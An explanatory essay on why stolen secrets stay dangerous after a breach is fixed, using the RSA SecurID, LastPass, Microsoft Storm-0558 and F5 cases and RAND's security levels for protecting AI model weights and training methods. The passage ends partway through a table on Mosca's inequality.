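# Secrets stolen before security hardening: what later protection cannot undo

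## What does better security change for a secret that has already been copied?

After thieves break into an organisation's computers, the organisation usually fixes the flaw, replaces passwords, limits who can open sensitive files and watches the network more closely. These measures, called hardening, stop attacks that used to succeed. They do not affect copies that thieves have already made, so hardening is late if such copies may already exist. This problem is familiar from commercial breaches such as the 2011 theft of the secret values behind RSA's SecurID login tokens. It now also concerns companies that build advanced AI, whose most valuable property is information. In 2023, an intruder got into the internal employee forum of one such company, OpenAI.

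### Copying and taking

This kind of theft is called exfiltration. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023) defines it, following the US standards body NIST, as the unauthorised transfer of data from a network, system or device. "Transfer" can mislead, because the thief usually makes a copy and leaves the original in place. The guide divides the work into four phases. An attacker finds the data, compresses or encrypts it to hide what it is, sends it to a machine under the attacker's control and, in some cases, erases the evidence of the earlier phases. The first three phases remove nothing that the owner would miss.

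American judges had to decide whether copying code counts as stealing it in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer on Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system, software that trades in fractions of a second. On 5 June 2009, his last day before joining a start-up that wanted a similar system, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and his command history. A jury convicted him and he was sentenced to 97 months in prison, but the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The judges reasoned that the federal law on stolen goods requires a physical taking, and that Aleynikov had neither taken physical control of anything nor deprived Goldman of the use of its code. In 2018, New York's highest court upheld a conviction under a state law, holding that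 a person can intend to appropriate something without intending to deprive its owner of it (New York Appellate Digest, 2018).

Goldman still had all of its code after the theft, though it stood to lose its lead. A team of programmers usually needs years to build such a system from scratch, but the founder of the start-up expected a working one within six months.

Copying also leaves the owner with nothing to recover, whereas police can take a stolen car back from the thief. A data thief can at most promise to delete the data, and nobody can check the promise, because destroying one copy doesn't show that no others exist. When an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency got into the systems of LockBit, a ransomware gang, investigators found data from victims who had paid, The Record reported. Victims still pay for such promises. In June 2025 a small US county government paid a group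 named Kairos about $1 million not to publish 1.6 million county files the group had copied, according to SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026). Kairos had encrypted nothing, so the county could still open every file and received only the group's promise for its money.

### Closing the way in, evicting the intruder, spoiling the copy

A defender who talks about "fixing" a breach may have any of three aims, and achieving one is little evidence of achieving the others. The case of PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for school districts, illustrates all three.

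In December 2024 an attacker got into a PowerSchool portal with a stolen login. WPR reported that the company deactivated the login, restricted access to the portal and reset all passwords, which prevented further access with the stolen login.

Closing the way in does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Skilled attackers try to set up hidden access that outlasts the break-in. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack and defence techniques, covers methods for keeping access through restarts and changed credentials, such as adding code that runs whenever a machine starts. This is why the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to design their defences on the assumption that somebody has already broken in. The American research organisation RAND (2024) states that most advanced intruders stay for years before anyone discovers them. The earlier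 study behind that statement concerned undisclosed software flaws, so "years" is only a rough guide to how long intruders stay.

Neither step touched the student data that the attacker had copied. PowerSchool could not make that data worthless, so it paid to have it deleted. By May 2025 somebody was using the data to extort the company's customers, and Education Week (2025) quoted PowerSchool's concession that the thieves might have kept it "despite assurances and evidence" to the contrary. The company could not say whether the new extortionists were the original thieves, but this makes little difference because anyone who holds a copy can make another. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the stolen data included names and contact details of students and staff, medical notes, some Social Security numbers and a small number of passwords. The password reset made the stolen passwords useless, but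 the other data was as useful to a criminal in May as it had been in December.

### Which secrets an owner can spoil

Stolen secrets fall into three classes, because what a defender can still do about a copy depends on its contents.

The owner can revoke some stolen secrets, which means making them worthless by changing what they open. A password, cryptographic key or login token has value only because some system accepts it, and the owner controls that system. When a bank card is stolen, for example, the bank cancels the number so that the thief can no longer use it. Revocation requires the owner to know which secrets were stolen, and it takes effect only from the moment of the change. The thief still has any information copied before then.

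Other secrets lose value with time, whatever the owner does. A supermarket's plan for its Christmas prices is valuable to a competitor in November and worthless in January. Unpublished knowledge of how to train AI models also goes stale, though less predictably. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that how long it stays valuable depends on how soon better methods replace it and how soon somebody else discovers the same thing independently. They think some techniques give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

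The remaining secrets stay useful to whoever copied them. A medical record is the clearest example, because a patient cannot cancel a diagnosis. An attacker can use stolen source code to learn how a program works until its owner rewrites the program. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic and keep it until somebody steals the key or builds a computer that can break the encryption. Changing the key after the recording protects new messages but leaves the old recording as vulnerable as before.

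The trained AI model belongs in this last class, with a qualification. A stolen model falls behind newer ones, so a commercial rival may soon lose interest in it. But it works as well years later as on the day of the theft, and it can still help cause the same harms unless defences against them have improved.

A single theft often yields items of all three kinds, as the PowerSchool theft partly did, so each item in a stolen archive has to be classified separately. When a company announces that it has "revoked" the stolen material, it has usually revoked only the keys.

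### What an AI developer has to lose

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024 it put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief needs computers and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The stolen copy then runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The size of the weights helps a defender. The largest models take up terabytes, so a developer can hold them on a few guarded servers, cap the rate at which data leaves and watch for unusual flows.

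Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run AI models better or more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights and include new model designs, ways of improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it faster. Such knowledge drives much of the field's progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. A thief cannot simply run an algorithmic secret, but can use it to improve models. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have used it to improve every model they trained from then on. That could be worth more than one set of weights to a thief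 with computers, data and good engineers, but a thief without them could do little except sell the secret.

Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than weights. They sit in code on developers' machines, in design documents, in messages between colleagues and in people's heads. From its second level of protection upwards, RAND's scheme for weights keeps them on servers and off laptops, but no company can do the same with an idea that its researchers need in order to work. Ideas also lack the protection of a large file size, since some of the most important fit into a few sentences. Experts at a workshop for a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 routes by which such secrets can escape. Six of them are additions to RAND's earlier work on weights, including former employees,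 people whom a skilled questioner coaxes into talking, and a glance at a screen over somebody's shoulder. The 20 participants worried most about human sources. This is the judgement of a small panel, not a count of actual leaks, but it fits with how easily people can remember and repeat an idea. The Second Circuit noted the same difficulty in 1966, when it said that the law on stolen goods would presumably not reach a thief who memorised a secret formula and wrote it down after crossing a state line.

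### RAND's five security levels

To compare defences, RAND ranks them by the strongest attacker they should stop. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and RAND attaches rough resources to each step:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
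| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Confidence is lower for RAND's higher security levels. RAND defines an SL1 system as one that can likely thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet attainable. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

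A security level describes the attacks that a system should withstand from now on, not how well it was protected in earlier years, when the same company may have stood two levels lower. Each level also applies to only one kind of asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep separate scales for weights and for insights, and they note that a company might reasonably hold its weights at level four and its insights at level two. Raising the insights to level four would mean networks cut off from the internet, strict rules on foreign travel and searches of staff as they leave secure rooms. A developer that announces a high security level may be referring only to its weights.

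Suppose a developer spends several years at SL2 and then reaches SL4. A foreign intelligence service will now find it far harder to copy the next model, as will other thieves who never got in before. But the service still has whatever it copied in the earlier years, which might be login keys that no longer work, training methods that may be out of date, or the complete weights of a former flagship model. The benefit of reaching a high security level late therefore depends partly on how much of what matters has already been copied.

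## Did replacing the tokens undo the theft of the RSA SecurID seeds?

In March 2011, intruders copied data about SecurID login tokens from RSA, a security company owned by the data-storage firm EMC. Some 40 million people used the tokens to reach their employers' networks. RSA eventually offered new tokens to nearly all its customers, and the replacement appears to have made the stolen data useless wherever customers completed it. However, attackers had already used the data at least once before the tokens were replaced.

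### How a token proves who is logging in

A SecurID token is a small device, typically a key fob, that displays a code which changes every 30 to 60 seconds. To log in, an employee types a username, a PIN and the current code. A thief therefore cannot log in with only a password, or use a code read over somebody's shoulder for long.

Each token contains a clock and its own secret number, called the seed. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin described the procedure in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011). The token feeds the seed and the time into a hash function, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, and displays the result as a code. When an employee types the code, the customer's server looks up which token belongs to the username and which seed belongs to the token, then does the same calculation with its own clock. If the two results match and the PIN is right, the server lets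 the employee in.

The server never has any contact with the token. Sophos' *RSA compromise*, by analysts at the security firm Secureworks, explains that a correct code therefore shows that somebody knows the seed and the algorithm, not that they hold the device. Anybody with a copy of the seed can run the calculation on a laptop and get the same code at the same moment. The algorithm was no great obstacle, since many of RSA's partners knew it. The seed was 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to guess, so stealing it was the only practical way to get it.

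The manufacturer also handles these seeds, because the same value has to be in both the token and the customer's records. Bellovin suggested that a company in RSA's position might keep backups of the seeds for years, for customers who lose their own records, or keep a master secret from which it could recalculate any seed using the token's serial number. He did not know whether RSA did either. He suspected that it had handled such obvious risks properly, and worried more about flaws in the administrative software. He was too optimistic, because by October 2011 RSA had acknowledged that the attackers had compromised the cryptographic keys behind SecurID, according to SiliconANGLE's *RSA Blames “Nation State” and Tag-Team Hackers for Ides of March* (2011). The theft from RSA had put thousands of organisations at risk, however well they guarded their own servers.

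### What a thief with the seeds still lacked

To get into an account with a stolen seed, a thief also has to know which customer and which user has the matching token, as well as that user's name and PIN. The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* compared this to finding a huge ring of keys without knowing which doors they fit. RSA made the same point in a Q&A for customers, which Rich (2011) quoted at length in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*. RSA added that it had never held some of the missing information.

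RSA relied on this in its first public letter. It wrote that it was "confident that the information extracted does not enable a successful direct attack" on SecurID customers, though the information could weaken their login systems "as part of a broader attack". Both statements were defensible. But companies bought tokens because attackers can easily steal usernames and passwords with fake emails or programs that record keystrokes. Against an attacker who had the seeds, customers again depended on secrets that are easy to steal. Secureworks noted that some customers did not require a PIN.

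Secureworks warned that an attacker might be able to match a stolen seed to its user after observing a small number of codes. As a rough example, suppose the thief has 40 million seeds and each code has six digits, which makes a million possible codes. The thief records one code and the time an employee typed it, then calculates what every seed would have displayed at that moment. About 40 wrong seeds will match by chance, along with the right one. A second code from the same employee almost certainly eliminates all the wrong ones.

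A keystroke recorder on one employee's computer would capture those codes together with the username and PIN, so two logins could supply everything the thief was missing. The thief could then use the seeds to produce valid codes until the customer replaced the token. Without the seeds, the same recording would yield only codes that expired within about a minute.

### Eighty-one days from disclosure to the offer

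RSA disclosed the theft on 17 March 2011. Its blog, which Breaking Defense quoted, traced the break-in to emails with the subject line "2011 Recruitment Plan". One employee retrieved the message from a junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which used a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to install a backdoor. RSA noticed the attack while it was still going on, which was unusual. Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony* to Congress as RSA's executive chairman, cited a Verizon finding that in 86 per cent of breaches studied, the victim learned of the breach from somebody else.

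RSA then gave its customers little help in deciding what to do about the tokens. Its *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* listed nine general recommendations, including strong passwords, care with suspicious emails and up-to-date software, but did not recommend new tokens. RSA also did not say whether the thieves had the seeds. It argued that details would put customers in more danger, The Register reported. Rich, writing on 21 March, thought this was backwards. Publicity about an unknown software flaw helps attackers because anybody who hears of it can exploit it, but only the thieves could exploit the SecurID data, and they already had it. One reader pointed out an exception, that the thieves might not know whose seeds they had, but called it unlikely.

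RSA quietly began replacing tokens for government agencies and defence firms, as Coviello admitted in June, according to SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach*. This did not protect Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter planes and spy satellites. On 21 May, 65 days after the disclosure, Lockheed's security staff found an intruder on the company's network. A week later, Lockheed Martin (2011) announced that they had detected the attack "almost immediately" and that no customer, program or employee data had been compromised. Even so, the company had shut down one of its networks, which was still out of use at the time of the announcement, according to Route Fifty's *'Significant' attack shuts down Lockheed network* (2011).

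Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, later gave a less reassuring account in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruder had logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including the partner's SecurID token. "We almost missed it," Adegbite said. Staff took the intruder for a new colleague until the account set off alarms by collecting data unrelated to the partner's work. They then blocked each attempt to move data out, and according to Adegbite nothing was lost. He placed the intrusion only "around May or early June", and the article mentions another attempt at about the same time, so this may not be the attack of 21 May. If it is, "almost immediately" overstates how quickly Lockheed detected it.

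RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used its data against Lockheed, according to the letter quoted in IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). On 6 June, 81 days after the disclosure, Coviello offered new tokens to customers who mainly used them to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. RSA would help banks and similar customers monitor transactions instead. The same week, according to eWeek's *RSA will replace SecurID tokens in response to Lockheed Martin attack*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have".

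Coviello also insisted in the June letter that the attack on Lockheed did "not reflect a new threat or vulnerability" in SecurID. This was meant to reassure, but if nothing about the threat had changed since March, the case for replacing the tokens had been just as strong then, which makes the delay harder to justify. In its *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, RSA's parent company EMC attributed the wider programme to "heightened customer concerns" after press coverage of the attack.

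RSA did have one good reason to wait a little. As Bellovin had pointed out, if a manufacturer derives its seeds from a master secret and a thief gets that secret, any token made before the manufacturer changes the secret is unsafe. A company that ships replacements before securing its own systems could be sending out seeds that the thief can also calculate. RSA therefore had to secure its systems before replacing the tokens, and EMC reported that it paused SecurID shipments while it did so. But the pause fell in the first quarter, which ended on 31 March, so it explains only about two of the nearly twelve weeks it waited.

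### What the replacement cost

EMC recorded a charge of $66.3 million in the second quarter of 2011 for the wider programme. That was about a third of RSA's revenue for the quarter, and RSA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, fell to 34.6 per cent from 69.1 per cent a year earlier. On 30 June EMC also had $81.3 million in reserve for the remaining work. The two figures can't be added together, because a charge of this kind adds to the reserve used to cover later bills. Computerworld (2011) noted that the $66.3 million excluded the hardening of RSA's own systems. StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012) included a forecast that EMC would release about $18 million of the reserve as surplus in 2012.

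Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated that replacing the tokens would cost $1.30 each, including shipping and support, or about $52 million for all 40 million. This was probably too low, given what EMC set aside for a programme that not every customer joined, though EMC's figure also covered transaction monitoring. Replacing Lockheed's 45,000 tokens would have cost under $60,000 at Litan's price and about $1.2 million at twenty times that price, a modest sum for a company with sales of $45.8 billion in 2010. Lockheed also had a network out of use for at least a week, reset every user's password and added another layer of security to remote logins, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.

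RSA could have limited its early costs by first replacing the tokens of the most likely targets, and it had a good idea who they were. Coviello said in an interview reported in *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) that the attackers' methods had led RSA to expect attacks on defence secrets. RSA's quiet replacement of defence firms' tokens suggests that it acted on this belief, but too slowly or too narrowly to cover Lockheed.

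### How many customers did the thieves get into?

Lockheed, RSA and US Cyber Command gave different accounts of how much the stolen data had helped later attackers. Lockheed told reporters that the theft from RSA was "a direct contributing factor" in the intrusion. Coviello testified on 4 October 2011 that RSA knew of "only one instance" in which the stolen information had played a part in an attack on another organisation, and that this organisation had reported the attack as unsuccessful. General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, told the Senate on 27 March 2012 that intruders had used the stolen data to breach the systems of "some non-DoD users" (users outside the Department of Defense) not long after the theft. He also said that at least one American defence contractor had fallen victim to people with "counterfeit credentials" (Alexander, 2012, *Statement of General Keith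 B. Alexander*).

This conflict is partly about definitions. If someone logs in with a partner's credentials but takes nothing, Alexander would call it a breach and Coviello would call it a failed attack.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on the number of victims. Reports in 2011 named two more contractors, L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman. L-3 executives said that attackers had used cloned SecurID tokens, eWeek reported, while Coviello saw no sign that either case was connected with the theft, according to Silicon UK. RSA depended mostly on its customers to report such attacks, and defence contractors have strong reasons not to. Alexander could draw on government intelligence, but he was also presenting his command's achievements to the senators who oversee it, just as Coviello was defending a product. Alexander also spoke loosely of a compromised "algorithm" and stolen "certificates",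 where most other accounts refer to seeds. The thieves probably got into more than one network, but Lockheed's is the only one that both the victim and RSA confirmed. None of the companies named in these accounts admitted to losing data.

### Why complete replacement worked

Cyber Command directed the replacement of every RSA token in the Defense Department. A year after the theft, it had seen no related intrusions into the department's networks, and Alexander partly credited the replacement.

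On its own, this is modest evidence. An intrusion may have gone undetected, and the department had other defences. Most SecurID customers also reported no intrusion, whether or not they replaced their tokens, probably because the thieves had no interest in them. The better argument for replacement is that once a customer's server holds only new seeds, it rejects codes generated from the old ones, so the thieves still have the old seeds but can't use them to get in.

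Replacing the tokens works only if the replacement is complete, because an attacker needs just one account that still accepts an old seed. The intruder Adegbite described came in as a business partner. A company that gave new tokens to its employees but overlooked its partners would have remained open to the same kind of intrusion.

Where the replacement was complete, the harm was confined to the time between the theft and the day a customer's server stopped accepting the old seeds. For Lockheed, this exposure window lasted about three months, most of which passed before anybody decided to replace the tokens. RSA had detected the theft while it was under way, and the physical swap took little of that time. In early June, about two weeks after finding the intruder, Lockheed had its new tokens in the mail and expected to finish within about a week.

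RSA's partial disclosure probably accounts for some of that time. Richard Stiennon, a critic quoted by Dark Reading in June, said that RSA had not told its customers enough for them to protect themselves. Secureworks had advised them in March to assume that the thieves had the seeds and knew which customers they belonged to. But a security manager who wanted to replace thousands of working tokens had only this outside inference to cite against RSA's statement that a direct attack was not possible. Cyber Command, which shared a site with the National Security Agency, was in a much better position to judge. Alexander said that it had recognised the danger immediately.

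It is uncertain how much time a franker letter would have saved. RSA was in private contact with defence firms, so Lockheed may have known more than the public and still waited. But for the thousands of customers without such contacts, what RSA wrote in March was most of the information they had until June.

New tokens could not affect anything else the thieves took from RSA, such as the "underlying software" that Alexander mentioned to the senators, or undo what an intruder had done before the tokens arrived. At Lockheed, alarms on outgoing data stopped the intruder from taking any data out in May. If the alarms had failed, the new tokens in June would have come too late to protect whatever the intruder had copied.

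## How do stolen data and code that cannot be revoked keep enabling attacks?

The SecurID thieves could use the seeds only through their victims' servers, but thieves can exploit much other stolen material without involving any system its owner controls. They can guess a copied file's password on their own computers, search stolen source code for flaws, or store an encrypted recording until a computer exists that can decrypt it. Even a key that the owner could cancel stays dangerous if nobody cancels it, as happened at Microsoft in 2023.

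### Unlimited guesses at the LastPass vaults

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps a customer's passwords, card details and private notes in an encrypted file called a vault. The customer opens the vault with a single master password. In September 2022 a thief copied backups of roughly 30 million vaults, according to *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, an analysis by TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency.

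LastPass does not hold its customers' master passwords, so the thief could not copy them. According to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, the customer's own device combines the master password with the username and puts them through a one-way calculation, by default 100,100 times. This produces the key that encrypts the vault. Nobody can guess the key itself, but a thief can guess the password, repeat the calculation and see whether the result opens the vault. A website can block an account after a few wrong guesses, but a thief with a copy of the vault can keep guessing for years.

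Changing a LastPass master password protects the vault on the company's servers, but a copy stolen before the change still opens with the old password.

The strength of the old password therefore decides how long the stolen copy stays locked. Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) mentions systems that can try millions of passwords a second. At one million a second, a thief could try every password of eight random lower-case letters in under two and a half days, but would need about 17 billion years to try every password of twelve random characters drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard. People seldom choose passwords at random, so real ones are guessed sooner than these figures suggest.

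The number of rounds also matters, because the thief must run as many rounds for each guess as the customer's device performs. An account set to 5,000 rounds would take about a twentieth as long to crack as one set to 100,100. LastPass had raised the number several times and had required twelve-character master passwords since 2018. But researchers found strong signs that it never moved many older customers to the new settings. The people who later lost money were often long-standing customers with fairly simple master passwords.

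In *12-22-2022*, a notice to customers, LastPass's chief executive Toubba (2022) acknowledged that the website addresses in the vaults were not encrypted. A thief could therefore see which customers had accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges before opening any vaults, and target them first. Some vaults also held a seed phrase, a list of words from which anyone can recalculate the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet and move its coins, a transfer that no bank can reverse.

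KrebsOnSecurity (2023) published the first detailed case that thieves were doing this. The researchers Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan had worked with dozens of people who had each lost six-figure sums. None showed signs of the hijacked email or phone accounts that usually precede such thefts, and all had kept a seed phrase in LastPass before the breach. That alone is weak evidence, since many cryptocurrency owners used LastPass. But the researchers also followed stolen coins to wallets that had received money from several victims, then traced and interviewed further victims, who could have used any password manager or none.

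US investigators reached the same conclusion in a March 2025 court filing about a theft of $150 million on 30 January 2024. The filing does not name the victim, but the blockchain researcher ZachXBT identified him as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. A Secret Service agent wrote that investigators believed the attackers were the same people who had breached the password manager LastPass, and prosecutors seized about $24 million of the proceeds. The agent was claiming probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires. LastPass replied that the authorities had shown it no conclusive evidence connecting any cryptocurrency theft to its breach.

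TRM Labs traced more than $28 million stolen in late 2024 and early 2025, and about $7 million more from a wave it identified in September 2025, three years after the data was copied. One Russian exchange received some of the money as late as October 2025. TRM relied on patterns in how the thieves moved the coins. It thinks Russian criminals were probably involved, but could not identify who had broken into LastPass.

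Estimates of the total vary widely. TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* cites findings by the wallet software maker MetaMask that point to nearly $100 million. CryptoSlate's *LastPass-linked crypto theft climbs to over $250 million* gives a figure for losses up to May 2024 from the Security Alliance, a group of security experts. These totals probably overlap, so they can't be added together. If the Security Alliance counted the $150 million theft, one victim accounts for up to three-fifths of its figure. TRM's $35 million is the lowest because it covers only the coins the firm could trace through a service that mixes many people's payments to hide their origin.

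The ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), a summary of the regulator's decision, states that the most sensitive data "remained encrypted at all times, even after exfiltration". This is a fair description of the files when they left LastPass, but neither the company nor the regulator can see what a thief later does with a copy. The court filing describes thieves using passwords stored in victims' vaults.

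Customers could have made the stolen copy useless by changing every password in the vault and moving their coins to a new wallet with a new seed phrase. Toubba told customers who used the default settings that there were "no recommended actions that you need to take at this time", and suggested that everyone else consider changing their stored passwords. This advice was sound for customers with a long, random master password, but too reassuring for customers with older accounts, who might never have checked how many rounds protected their vaults. Bax said that some people moved their money after his warning in 2023, and that the continuing thefts showed how many had not.

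### A signing key that Microsoft forgot to retire

When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, an identity system gives their browser a token, a kind of digital pass, signed with a secret key. The mail service lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature, so a thief with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several investigators tie to the Chinese state, used such a key in May and June 2023. The group may have had earlier experience with stolen secrets, since Google's researchers linked at least one entity connected with it to the 2011 theft from RSA.

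Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry. Microsoft replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had planned to move these keys to the automatic system its business customers already had, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no alarm to tell staff when a key was too old. The 2016 key still worked more than two years after its planned retirement.

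The key should have opened only consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that distinguished between them. Some services, including email, then accepted either type. With the key and this flaw, the group could open practically any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

The group used this access sparingly, and Microsoft believes it weighed what it could learn against the risk of being noticed. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It also took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, shortly before the secretary of state travelled to Beijing. The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it paid extra for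 a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert, named "Big Yellow Taxi", to search it.

Nine months later Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and it had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest insider to a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 the company announced that the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. It remained unclear whether the group had also taken other keys.

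Microsoft suspects a link with an earlier intrusion. Between April and August 2021, Storm-0558 was inside its corporate network, using the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. The group was looking for documents about login systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that it found the key there. The key was due to be retired in March 2021. If Microsoft had retired it on time, it would have been useless in the known attacks two years later, whether it was stolen during this intrusion or before it.

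Retiring the key on schedule would have stopped these attacks no matter when it was stolen, even if nobody at Microsoft had discovered the theft. This is the main advantage of replacing keys routinely. A capable group might still have stolen a current key instead, but it could have used that key only until the next replacement.

### F5's source code as a guide to flaws

Many government agencies and large companies route their internet traffic through BIG-IP, a family of products from the American company F5 that also controls access to internal applications. *Threat Brief*, from the Unit 42 research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reports more than 600,000 computers behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet.

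On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that a state-backed group had stolen part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws F5 had not yet announced. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reported from the company's regulatory filing that F5 had detected the break-in on 9 August, 67 days earlier. By then the group had been in the network for at least a year. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the group also took some customers' configuration data, and that investigators attributed the theft to a Chinese espionage group. Independent reviewers found no sign that the group had altered F5's code. Such changes could have given it access to customers' networks through every later update.

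The stolen notes on flaws are most dangerous before F5 publishes fixes, and each fix that a customer installs makes the matching note useless against that customer. The source code stays useful for longer, because whoever has it can search it directly for new flaws, while other attackers have to probe the finished product from outside. F5 will not know about flaws that only the thief has found, so customers who install every published update are still exposed to them. Code leaked from AI developers gives attackers similar help.

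Software companies also reuse code from one version to the next, so a stolen copy can stay relevant for years. The flaw CVE-2025-53521, for example, persisted across releases in four version lines, from 15.1 to 17.5.

That flaw is also the best public evidence of what attackers have done to BIG-IP since the theft. F5 announced and fixed it on 15 October 2025, the day it disclosed the break-in, and said the flaw could make a system stop working. In March 2026, F5 revised this assessment to say that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands on the machine without logging in, and raised its severity score to 9.8 out of 10. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were already exploiting it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). The Dutch cyber security centre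 had also observed attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager* warned that an attack could compromise the whole system.

In March neither F5 nor CISA connected these attacks with the theft. The connection is plausible, because F5 evidently knew of the flaw when it disclosed the break-in, so the stolen notes may have covered it. But an attacker could also have found the flaw without the stolen files, by comparing the corrected program with the previous version. Attacks before 15 October 2025 would point towards the theft, but F5 has not said when the first attack happened.

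### Recorded traffic and Mosca's inequality

Whether someone can later read a recording of encrypted traffic depends on how the two computers agreed on their key. They usually use public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the key from a recording of that exchange and then decrypt the traffic that followed. Many systems create a fresh key for each connection and delete it afterwards, so that someone who later steals a server's long-term key cannot read old recordings. This does not help against a quantum computer, which would calculate the deleted key from the recording itself.

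Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to a comparison of three lengths of time. Let *x* be the number of years for which a secret must last, *y* the number of years an organisation needs to move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the present kind. The organisation will lose secrets if

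*x* + *y* > *z*.

The organisation keeps using the old encryption until it completes the move, *y* years from now. The last message it sends that way must stay secret for another *x* years, until *x* + *y*. If the old encryption fails before then, *z* years from now, an eavesdropper who kept a recording can read the message while it is still sensitive. When *x* is no greater than *z*, the organisation stands to lose *x* + *y* − *z* years of traffic, but it can still avoid the loss by moving faster. When *x* is greater than *z*, it has already lost some secrets, because messages sent today or in recent years will still be sensitive when the encryption fails. Even completing the move tomorrow would not recover those.

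The value of *y* is the easiest to find. In November 2024, the US standards body NIST proposed to stop approving the vulnerable methods after 2035. An organisation that took all the permitted time would have a *y* of about nine years from the end of 2026. Some messaging services moved much sooner. Signal added protection against later quantum decryption in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024.

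Nobody knows *z*. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that somebody would break 2,048-bit RSA, a common key size, by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million qubits, the error-prone units with which a quantum computer calculates. In May 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week. No existing machine had nearly that many, but a twentyfold fall in six years makes it harder to rely on a long *z*. A better attack using ordinary computers would also shorten *z*.

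The table applies the inequality to a break at the end of 2031, Mosca's even-odds date, and to breaks five and ten years later. It assumes the organisation completes its move at the end of 2035. Messages recorded after the year-end shown in each entry will still be sensitive when the encryption fails.

| How long the secret must last | Break in 2031 (*z* = 5) | Break in 2036 (*z* = 10) | Break in 2041 (*z* = 15) |
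|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, such as a product launch | 2030 | none at risk | none at risk |
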